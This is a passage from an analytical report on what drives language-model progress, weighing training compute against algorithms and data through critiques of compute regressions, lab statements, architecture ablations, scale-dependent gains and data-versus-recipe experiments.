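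This way of counting compute undermines one of the paper's main findings, that technical progress matters most below the frontier. Mertens and colleagues look for the smallest model from a major developer that scores at least 15%. Google's Flan UL2 reached that level with about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did so with about 2.5 × 10²¹, a 50-fold reduction. Their decomposition attributes +0.7 in log-odds to shared progress and +0.8 to secret sauce. But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by pruning a 15-billion-parameter model and training the result on about 94 billion tokens, with the larger model as teacher. Six times 4 billion parameters times 94 billion tokens is 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the paper's figure covers only that last step. The larger model had already trained on about 8 trillion tokens, which took some 7 × 10²³ FLOP, so with the teacher included, the compute behind the score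 rose more than fivefold. Microsoft's high efficiency may have a similar origin, since its small Phi models learn largely from text that bigger models wrote.

### From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5

Mertens and colleagues compare the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. They divide this gain as follows.

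| Component | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Scaling | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 |
| Model residual | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Scaling alone accounts for more than the whole gain. The scaling term is the slope of 0.789 multiplied by the increase in training compute, which rose 3.7 orders of magnitude, from about 8 × 10²³ to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The developer term is OpenAI's coefficient minus Meta's. The residual is large and negative because GPT-4.5 scored well below what the equation predicts for an OpenAI model of its size, and Llama 2 70B scored well above what it predicts for a Meta model of its size.

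The 80 to 90% figure is instead the share of a model's performance level that the scaling term accounts for, which rose from 77% for Llama 2 70B to 88% for GPT-4.5. This share depends on the starting point from which each model's compute is measured. A starting point of about 10¹⁸ FLOP reproduces both published figures, while 10²¹ FLOP gives 62% and 84% with the same coefficients. Changes in log-odds do not depend on the starting point, so they are the better test of the claim.

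If scaling contributed 2.9 and the total gain was 2.5, everything other than compute, taken together, made the newer model worse. In compute terms, GPT-4.5 would have used each operation about a third as efficiently as Llama 2 70B had 19 months earlier. This is hard to believe, because the same regression finds a 7.5-fold shared improvement and every other estimate of software progress is positive. Perhaps GPT-4.5 was unusually inefficient, but it is at least as likely that its compute figure is too high or that the slope is too steep for models of its size.

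### Uncertain compute and a flatter slope

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues took parameter and token counts from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. As a check, they repeat the analysis without those models. DeepSeek V3 (73.2%) then becomes the best model of the last period, and the scaling term falls to +1.5. The table for this check contains an error, since its four components sum to 1.2 but its printed total is 2.5. The gain calculated from the scores is 1.8. Scaling accounts for about 80% of that gain, so the result appears to hold.

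However, DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek's published specifications. The paper's compute figure, about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, matches the formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, if N includes all 671 billion parameters. Using only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 18 times less. With the slope unchanged, the scaling term drops from +1.5 to +0.5, and scale explains about a quarter of the gain from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek V3.

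Outsiders' estimates for closed models could contain the same mistake, since several of those models may also be mixtures of experts, so a tenfold overestimate for GPT-4.5 is worth testing. The slope is also worth testing because it differs between smaller and larger models. Mertens and colleagues split the 122 models from major developers at the median amount of compute and find a slope of 1.096 for the smaller half and 0.467 for the larger half, which includes GPT-4.5. The next table recalculates the scaling term for the step from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, and its last column shows how much more efficient software must have become each year to supply the rest of the gain.

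| Slope | GPT-4.5's compute | Scaling term | Share of total gain | Implied software progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.789 | 4 × 10²⁷ | +2.9 | 115% | 0.5× |
| 0.789 | 4 × 10²⁶ | +2.1 | 84% | 2× |
| 0.467 | 4 × 10²⁷ | +1.7 | 68% | 12× |
| 0.467 | 4 × 10²⁶ | +1.3 | 50% | 50× |

The published combination implies that software got worse. Making both changes implies that it improved 50-fold a year, and only MIRI's highest estimates for catching up with older models come close to that rate. With only one of the changes, software improved 2-fold or 12-fold a year, which is close to the range of the other estimates, and scale accounts for 68 to 84% of the gain.

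The two corrections are also unlikely to apply in full together, because errors in the compute estimates flatten the slope. If the logarithm of true compute has a standard deviation of 0.6 among the larger models and the estimates add random errors with a standard deviation of 0.4, the regression will recover only 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, of the true slope. An estimate of 0.467 would then correspond to a true slope of about 0.68. Overestimating compute for only the highest-scoring models also flattens the slope, because they then appear to have needed more compute to reach their scores. All the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI models in the sample are in the larger half, so such errors would be concentrated there. The slope of 0.467 is also based on just 61 models and may not apply at compute levels as low as Llama 2 70B's.

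The choice of the last model matters as much as either correction. OpenAI reached its score with a very large training run, whereas DeepSeek reached a lower score with far fewer operations. Because a comparison between two models favors the input that the newer model's developer relied on most, most of the gain is attributed to scale when the last model is OpenAI's, but only about a quarter when it is DeepSeek's.

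Mertens and colleagues also exclude ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because their data do not record the compute these models use while answering. The exclusion is reasonable, but it changes which model counts as the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of Kaplan's statement, reports that GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss and scored 137. Reasoning training thus raised OpenAI's score more than a bigger pre-training run did, and o3 later reached 149. Mertens and colleagues report that scale explains less of frontier progress when reasoning models are included, although it remains the largest factor.

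The results are similar on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems. Shared progress is 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and compute's share of the best model's performance is 73% instead of 75%. But this analysis uses the same kind of compute data, so it cannot show whether those data are accurate.

These tests support a narrower claim than the paper's. Among models without reasoning training, up to early 2025, larger training runs were probably the biggest single source of gains for the companies that spent the most on them. Their share of those gains could easily be 60% or 85%, and it was much lower for an efficient developer such as DeepSeek.

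### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind credit

Anthropic's account of 2026 is very different. According to 机器之心's summary, Kaplan wrote in December that algorithms had improved so quickly in recent years that they dominated capability growth, and that total training compute now reflects a model's ability much less well than pre-training loss does. Of the 2026 Claude models that took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some advanced the frontier and many took much less. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run.

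IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish added two qualifications: Anthropic cannot see other developers' figures, but it believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If that is correct, Anthropic's experience is a poor guide to how other companies improve.

A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is useful evidence even without Kaplan's explanation of it. Mertens and colleagues use an estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. A Claude model that surpassed GPT-4.5 a year later with less than 10²⁶ FLOP used under a fortieth of that compute, or under a quarter if GPT-4.5's true figure is ten times lower. The advance cannot come from a larger training run, so it must come from better data, algorithms or post-training. This inference fails only if GPT-4.5 itself took less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

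Three gaps remain in Anthropic's account. The first concerns the word "most". According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the 10²⁶ figure includes post-training. But Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the statement is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having exceeded it, and probably Opus 5.5. These are among Anthropic's most capable models. Nesov had guessed that the earlier Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After the disclosure, he halved his estimate of the chips behind them, from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100s to 25,000. He had based the earlier figure partly on assumptions about what the models cost to run, and he could fit the new one by changing assumptions about how fully the chips were used and how precise the arithmetic was. Such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

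Second, a ceiling on compute doesn't show how fast compute grew. Suppose that Anthropic's best model took 10²⁵ FLOP in one year and 8 × 10²⁵ two years later. Both are below 10²⁶, but compute grew eightfold. If software also improved eightfold over the same period, the two would have contributed equally. To show that algorithms dominated, Anthropic would have to publish the compute used for successive models, but Kaplan gave only the limit. The loss figures can't separate the two contributions, because both a larger run and a better recipe lower the loss.

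Third, the figure counts single training runs, while Anthropic's total compute use has grown very fast. Josh You of Epoch AI puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Part of that pays for serving customers. But Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. His account credits algorithms with whatever those experiments find, even though the experiments depend on compute.

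Google DeepMind gave compute more prominence in its account of Gemini 4 Argon, the subject of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to the news site Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the lab's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate, and Argon scored above the trend. Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend gain to more compute and to organisational investment.

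Google DeepMind's explanation conflicts with Kaplan's less than it seems to, because Google DeepMind explained why one model departed from a trend and Kaplan explained the trend itself. Better algorithms could have produced most of the steady rise at both companies, while an unusually large investment lifted Argon above it. "Organisational investment" is also hard to separate from other causes. More staff and better tools improve a model through its algorithms and data, so listing them alongside compute leaves unclear how much of the gain came from algorithms and how much from data.

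Companies know their inputs far better than outsiders do, so their statements about them deserve weight. Anthropic's figure is credible partly because releasing it went against the company's interests. McCandlish acknowledged that it helps competitors, and Anthropic has argued for lower legal thresholds that would cover more of its own models. Companies' claims about what causes capability gains have no comparable support. A company can test such a claim by training models that combine an old recipe with new compute, at least at a smaller scale, and Anthropic may well have done so. Until it publishes the results, Kaplan's judgement is that of a very well-informed expert with an interest in his company being known for efficient research. Google has a similar interest in compute being decisive, because it has more computing power than almost any of its rivals.

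Access to a developer's internal evidence does not settle attribution either. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside evaluation group, examined non-public evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, about which both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips.

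Better disclosure would at least narrow the disagreement about inputs. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute and said it would admit evaluators from several outside organisations, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams. With compute figures for each model, evaluators could replace the guesses in regressions like that of Mertens and colleagues. They would still need models that combine an old recipe with a new scale to measure how much the recipe and the scale each contributed.

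## Ablation experiments on algorithms, and gains that grow with scale

To separate the effect of a training recipe from the effect of scale, researchers have to train old and new recipes under the same conditions. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT FutureTech did this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (current version November 2026). They found that most improvements since 2017 save little compute, and that nearly all of the large savings come from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

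### Testing one component at a time

To measure a component's compute-equivalent gain, a researcher picks a loss that every version of the model can reach. The researcher then trains the modern recipe and a copy with that component replaced by an older one, and counts the operations each needs to reach that loss. If the modern version needs 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and the altered one needs 3 × 10¹⁵, the modern component has a gain of 1.5.

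Gundlach and colleagues ran these tests on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, using 20 tokens of web text per parameter. They tried at least three learning rates (the size of the adjustment at each training step) for each version, because a rate that suits the new component can make the old one perform worse. Their threshold was a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached. A model with that loss typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 200, so these tests compare very weak models.

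| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer, which keeps signals in the network at a steady size | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter | SGD, which uses one step size for all | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding, which tells the model how far apart two tokens are | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
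| SwiGLU, a non-linear function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler kind of normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Cosine schedule for the learning rate | Linear or square-root schedule | under 1.05× |

No component doubles efficiency. Some probably matter more in practice than their gains in the table. The training sequences were only 128 tokens long, and Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain from rotary encoding to depend on sequence length. They also note that several components which barely reduce the operation count make training more stable. This matters because a large run that fails halfway wastes far more compute than a better schedule saves.

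### Why the separate gains do not multiply

If the components worked independently, their gains would multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with a "retro" transformer that reverts four components at once: the non-linear function, the normalisation, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version needs 3.55 times less compute than the retro one, but the measured factor was 1.33.

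They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading kind of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. In this comparison, the separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

Their explanation is that the parts of a modern recipe are suited to one another. Putting one old part back creates a mismatch, and the ablation attributes the resulting drop in performance to that part. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

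Overlap between inventions matters when estimating their combined gain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that frontier companies often find gains of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold (quoted in Josephson 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). Five independent 1.2-fold gains would multiply to about 2.5-fold. If they overlapped as much as the retro transformer's four components did, the total would be only about 1.2-fold.

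The size of the overlap is uncertain, however. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to models of many sizes. When they use individual training runs instead, the modern transformer's gain is 2.7 over the retro version and 5.9 over the LSTM. Both methods put the combined gain below the predicted product of 3.55, but 2.7 is much closer to it than 1.33 is.

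### The transformer's advantage over the LSTM

The ablations explain less than a tenfold gain, while Ho and colleagues' estimate for the same era is 22,000-fold. To see whether scale could explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size, with 40 tokens per parameter, and fitted a curve to the best loss L that each design reached with compute C:

transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

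LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is the estimated loss floor. Ten times the compute removes 19% of the transformer's loss above that floor but only 14% of the LSTM's, so the LSTM needs a growing multiple of the transformer's compute to match it. Setting the two equations equal gives a multiple proportional to C^0.39 (because 0.093/0.067 is 1.39), which grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

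The transformer is 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 (3.4 above the floor), 29 times at a loss of 4.4 (2.5 above the floor), and about 77 times at the compute of leading models in 2017. Only the first figure comes from the range that the LSTM runs covered, and the other two are extrapolated. According to the fitted curve, the LSTM would need roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, but the largest LSTM in the study, with 20.5 million parameters and trained on 820 million tokens, used about 10¹⁷ FLOP.

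The newer transformer components did not show the same pattern. The retro transformer has an exponent of 0.089 against the modern one's 0.093, and swapping AdamW for SGD also left the exponent almost unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat these gains as the same at every scale. That is reasonable within the experiments, but Gundlach and colleagues are less cautious with the LSTM's curve. If the small difference between the retro and modern exponents held up to 10²³ FLOP, the newer components' combined gain would roughly double.

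### Rebalancing parameters and data

The other scale-dependent change came in 2022, when Hoffmann's team corrected the balance between parameters and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any increase in compute into parameters. The new rule, known as Chinchilla scaling after the model Hoffmann's team trained with it, increases parameters and training text about equally. Later studies traced the earlier error to small experiments, to not counting the parameters in the model's vocabulary table, and to a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

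The change requires no new architecture, so Gundlach and colleagues could calculate its gain without training anything. They assume that the loss formula from Hoffmann's team is correct. For each budget, they calculate the loss that Kaplan's allocation would give, then find the smaller budget that would reach the same loss with the formula's best allocation. At 10²³ FLOP, Kaplan's rule allocates the budget to about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion training tokens, while the best allocation is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. The next table evaluates their formula at several budgets.

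| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6× |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1× |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2× |
| 10²² | 3.4× |
| 10²³ | 7.3× |
| 10²⁴ | 18× |

The two rules agree near 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the gain from the new rule rises quickly from 10²² FLOP onwards. A developer who tested the new rule on a 10¹⁹-FLOP model would have found no benefit, which may be one reason nobody corrected the mistake until 2022. The calculation depends on the accuracy of the loss formula, and it measures the gain against developers who followed the 2020 advice exactly.

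### The extrapolated total

Gundlach and colleagues use these results to estimate the combined gain at the compute that leading models used each year, which grew 4.2-fold annually. They did not test mixture-of-experts designs, so they take a 2-fold gain for these from earlier studies. The combined gain reaches 3,360-fold by 2023, which on a logarithmic scale is 81% of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues inferred from released models.

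The switch from the LSTM to the transformer and the rebalancing of parameters and data together account for 88% of the total gain, again on a logarithmic scale. The other 12% corresponds to a factor of about 2.6, from the 2-fold gain from mixture of experts multiplied by the 1.33-fold gain from newer transformer components.

The contrast is sharper when compute is held constant. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses an earlier version of the paper, which put the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout, the same algorithms would have produced a 155-fold gain, almost all of it from the switch to the transformer.

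The total is much less certain than the explanation behind it. The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML gives a 2023 figure of 6,930-fold, twice the figure in the current version. In the current version, Gundlach and colleagues vary the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25% while holding the LSTM's measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total then ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the low end leaves more than a third of Ho and colleagues' gain unexplained, while the high end exceeds the whole gain.

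Even a close match with the measured gain would not be reassuring, because the calculation leaves out improvements that should have contributed to that gain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, points to methods that let models handle long texts, such as less compute-intensive forms of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones). It concludes that any account explaining the whole gain without these methods must contain some inaccuracies. The calculation also leaves out better data, and training experiments discussed later in this report suggest that this omission is large.

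### Growth rates that depend on the old model

When gains change with scale, the yearly rate of progress depends on which old model an analyst uses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that share one recipe but use increasing amounts of training compute.

Compared with an LSTM, the models' compute-equivalent gain grows 63% a year, because compute rises 4.2-fold a year and the transformer's advantage rises with it. Compared with a dense transformer, in which the whole network processes every token, the gain stays at 2-fold. Compared with a transformer that follows the 2020 allocation rule, the gain's growth rate changes as compute rises. The rebalancing formula gives almost no growth while compute rises from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, but about 60% growth in a year that starts at 10²² FLOP.

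The comparison with the LSTM correctly measures how much compute the old method would now need. But to measure recent algorithmic progress, an analyst has to compare this year's recipe with last year's at the same compute.

The zero in the example assumes that mixture of experts cuts compute 2-fold at every scale, which later experiments contradict. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and measured how much more compute a dense model needs to reach the same loss as a mixture-of-experts model. The ratio rose steadily with the training budget, and also as the mixture-of-experts model used a smaller share of its experts for each token.

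From these runs they predicted a gain of more than 7-fold at 10²² FLOP for a design that activates 3.1% of its experts. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a lower training loss and did slightly better on benchmarks with about a seventh of the compute. This is one pair of models from a company with its own mixture-of-experts product, but they made the prediction before running the test.

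Earlier comparisons may have understated the gain from mixture-of-experts models by training them and dense models on the same amount of text per parameter. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum post about the MIT paper, cites experiments that varied model size and data at a fixed compute budget, and reads them as showing a 3-fold gain when one expert in eight is active and a 6-fold gain when one in 32 is. To get the full benefit, the mixture-of-experts model needs three or six times as many training tokens per active parameter as a dense one, respectively.

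If the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute, progress measured against a dense transformer is no longer zero, and even more of the total depends on scale. Replacing the 2-fold gain with a 7-fold gain would raise the 2023 total from 3,360-fold to almost 12,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the gain may depend on scale, but they place the better designs outside the period they study.

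### How far small experiments can be trusted

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics processors. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) says the study extrapolates "heroically" over five orders of magnitude. The LSTM curve uses only runs above 10¹⁶ FLOP, and the largest used about 10¹⁷, so its slope is based on roughly one order of magnitude of compute. The extrapolation for the LSTM is even longer, because on these estimates it would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match a transformer trained with 10²² FLOP, eight orders of magnitude beyond its largest run.

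The models are also unusually small. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and the largest LSTM stores 384 numbers for each, which takes up 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters. The part that carries the memory forward makes up only about 6%. In a large model the proportions would be reversed, and the slope might not stay the same. The 2020 scaling rule was wrong partly because of small models and the treatment of vocabulary parameters.

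Tuning is another problem, because thousands of engineers have spent years improving the transformer but not the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues searched for a good learning rate at 11 model sizes and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than a one-layer one. But they also found that turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

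The extrapolation is sensitive to far smaller improvements. If better tuning of the LSTM closed a quarter of the gap between the two exponents, its loss at 10¹⁷ FLOP would be only about 0.04 lower (4.74 instead of 4.78), but the 2023 total would fall from 3,360-fold to roughly 500-fold. The paper reports a confidence interval of ±0.001 for the LSTM's exponent, but this reflects how well a line fits the runs, not how well they were tuned.

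A better recurrent network can keep up with transformers. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared a redesigned LSTM with a transformer of the type used for Llama 2. They trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. The redesigned LSTM had the lower loss at every level of compute.

Some of its advantage comes from the sequences of 8,192 tokens, since the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the length, while a recurrent network's grows in proportion to it. The design also borrows the transformer's alternating layers, and several of the researchers work for NXAI, a company that develops it. Still, the largest run used at least 80,000 times the compute of any of the MIT transformers, and the results suggest that the LSTM's poor scaling was a fault of the old design, not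 of recurrent networks in general. Gundlach and colleagues excluded designs from after 2018 because they wanted to measure progress from what was available in 2012. That baseline is right for a history of efficiency but poor for estimating what would have happened without the transformer, because researchers might have repaired the LSTM instead.

Data from released models also give a smaller advantage than the extrapolation. Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's gain over the other architectures in their sample, mostly LSTMs and similar networks, at 7.2-fold, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. They used 103 transformers and 127 other models, most trained with between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Across much of that range, the MIT curves imply an advantage in the hundreds. The two results are not strictly incompatible, because their time trend could have absorbed an advantage that grows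 over time, and some of the other architectures were better than a plain LSTM. But even the 77-fold figure for 2017 is above their interval.

Gains can also shrink with scale. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, said that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI. A 1.87-fold gain in a model with 3.6 million parameters may therefore grow substantially or disappear in a model a hundred thousand times larger. Gundlach and colleagues tested how gains change with scale for the newer components as a group but not for each one, so a component whose gain grows could offset one whose gain shrinks.

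The experiments also hold the dataset fixed and cover only pre-training. They give good evidence that the transformer improves faster with compute than the LSTM of its time, and that the familiar refinements since 2017 each bring only a small gain. The size of the transformer's advantage at the frontier is still a guess.

### Compute-dependent and compute-independent innovations

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested the same idea on models 14 to 30 times larger than the one in the MIT ablations. They call an innovation compute-independent if it helps by a similar amount at small and large scale, and compute-dependent if it helps mainly in large runs and has little effect or even hurts performance in small ones.

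The experiments used versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Every run lasted 50,000 steps. The target was the baseline's final loss, and each altered version's gain depended on how many steps it needed to reach that target. A version that reached it after 25,000 steps had a gain of 2. If a version never reached the target, its own best loss became the target instead, and the comparison was with how quickly the baseline had reached that loss.

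| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention, which shares stored information to save memory | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention, which relates each token to only some earlier ones | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| FlashAttention, which reorders the calculation to suit the chip's memory | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
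| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| The last three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sanderson and colleagues interpret the top two rows as compute-dependent innovations and the rest as compute-independent ones, but the results support this only weakly. The supposedly compute-dependent changes went from harmful to roughly neutral, so no run showed the large benefit that defines the category. The supposedly compute-independent changes helped much less when the model roughly doubled in size, and their combined gain fell by half.

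At least two entries also conflict with the paper's method. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42 and the baseline never went below 3.54. A version that beats the baseline within the same number of steps must have a gain of at least 1, but the paper reports 0.96. Multi-query attention has the same problem by a smaller margin. If the losses are correct, sparse attention already helped at this size, which would support the paper's theory better than the published figure does.

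The runs were also short, at 50,000 steps, or about a twelfth of the steps needed to fully train the larger model. A change that speeds up early learning can look valuable in such a test without improving the final model.

The separate gains from the three changes multiply to 3.65 in the smaller model and 1.92 in the larger, slightly more than the measured combined gains of 3.48 and 1.80. The gains therefore overlap slightly, rather than reinforcing one another as Sanderson and colleagues suggest. The overlap is larger in the MIT experiments, probably because the retro transformer reverts parts that later designers chose to work together.

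For innovations too expensive to test, Sanderson and colleagues use published results to estimate gains of 20- to 50-fold for the transformer, 7- to 11-fold for mixture of experts and about 5- to 7-fold for sparse attention, against about 1.7-fold each for layer normalisation and rotary encoding. The upper figures are unreliable. The 50-fold estimate compares a single transformer with an ensemble of older translation networks, and an ensemble uses several times the compute of one network for a modest improvement. The 11-fold estimate compares the processor hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in their data, chips and many other features besides mixture of experts.

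Josephson, one of the study's co-authors, estimates that perhaps 99% of past gains came from compute-dependent innovations. Measured in logarithms, the survey's own estimates give 86 to 89%, close to the 88% from the MIT experiments. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the two studies count different innovations as compute-dependent. Sanderson and colleagues include mixture of experts and sparse attention but leave out the rebalancing of parameters and data, while Gundlach and colleagues include the rebalancing and treat mixture of experts as a constant gain. The results agree mainly because both studies attribute the largest share to the transformer. Neither study measured the transformer's advantage at anything close to the scale of a modern training run.

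## Experiments that vary training data and model recipe together

The MIT ablations used the same web text for every model, so they could not measure what better text contributes. Comparing released models cannot settle this either. DeepMind's 2021 Gopher models used about a tenth of the compute of the 2023 Pythia and Cerebras-GPT families to reach similar scores on HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible ending to a passage. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* cites this as evidence for better methods, since none of the three families used distillation or text aimed at the test. Someone replied that the training text could explain it, because Gopher's corpus contained about 20 times as much text from books. Both explanations fit the scores. Separating them would require training models with Gopher's recipe on the other families' corpus, and with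 their recipes on Gopher's.

Estimates of "algorithmic progress" include the effect of better data because analysts count any gain that compute does not explain as software progress, and they do not record each model's training data. Epoch AI points out that 10-fold progress a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not very different. Gains that grow with scale could explain part of this.

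Epoch AI draws on Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the model developer Zyphra, who argues that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Developers once trained on web pages with little selection. They now filter, rewrite and generate text to suit the tasks they want models to do well, and they spend heavily on it. Surge AI, which supplies human-labelled data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025. Millidge cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of how much synthetic text can improve a small model. Epoch AI is not fully convinced, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

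### Why loss cannot compare models trained on different text

Loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different corpora. If researchers test each model on text held out from its own corpus, a model trained on a corpus full of repeated legal notices gets a low loss without having learned much, because such notices are easy to predict. Testing the models on one shared text avoids this problem but favours the model whose corpus more closely resembles that text.

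According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI compared 13 of its base models (models before post-training) on a fixed sample from its own codebase. Doubling the share of code in a model's training text would probably improve its score, even if the model became worse at everything else.

Pre-training loss can be an unreliable guide to benchmark performance, even when models train on identical text. In *ArchSpace* (2026), which includes models with about a billion parameters, every pre-training run finished within 1% of the lowest loss, but the recipe with the lowest loss did not have the highest benchmark score.

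The MIT group and Ho and colleagues both measured progress by how well models predict text, so the totals in the previous section might hardly reflect a corpus that mainly helps a model answer questions. Multiplying the MIT total by a data gain measured on benchmarks would mix two different measures.

### Six years of recipes and six years of corpora

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, and Jerry Han, a college student, varied the training data and the model recipe in the same experiment and scored the resulting models on benchmarks. In this factorial design, researchers train models on different combinations of recipe and corpus, so they can measure the effect of each and see whether the effect of one depends on the other.

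For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose an open model recipe and a public training corpus. Each recipe combined the publicly known improvements of its time, such as changes to architecture, optimizer, initial parameter values and learning-rate schedule. The first recipe was GPT-2's, and the last was that of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The earliest corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 corpus was UltraFineWeb, whose makers started from far larger web scrapes and used a classifier to select the text most likely to improve a model.

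Patel and Han trained models with different combinations of training data and recipe at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tuned the learning rate. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0-fold and better recipes gave 3.7-fold. Over six years, that is about 1.5-fold a year from data and 1.2-fold a year from recipes. Data accounts for 66% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. The recipe gain is somewhat higher than the 1.3- or 2.7-fold gain the MIT group found for the modern transformer over the retro one. Both comparisons start from a transformer, so they leave out the switch from the LSTM.

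Patel and Han also compared pairings of recipe and corpus in a grid at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A linear model with one effect for the corpus and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variance in scores. They concluded that progress in corpora and progress in recipes are mostly independent, so a new corpus can be useful without a new recipe, and vice versa.

### Why the two gains do not multiply

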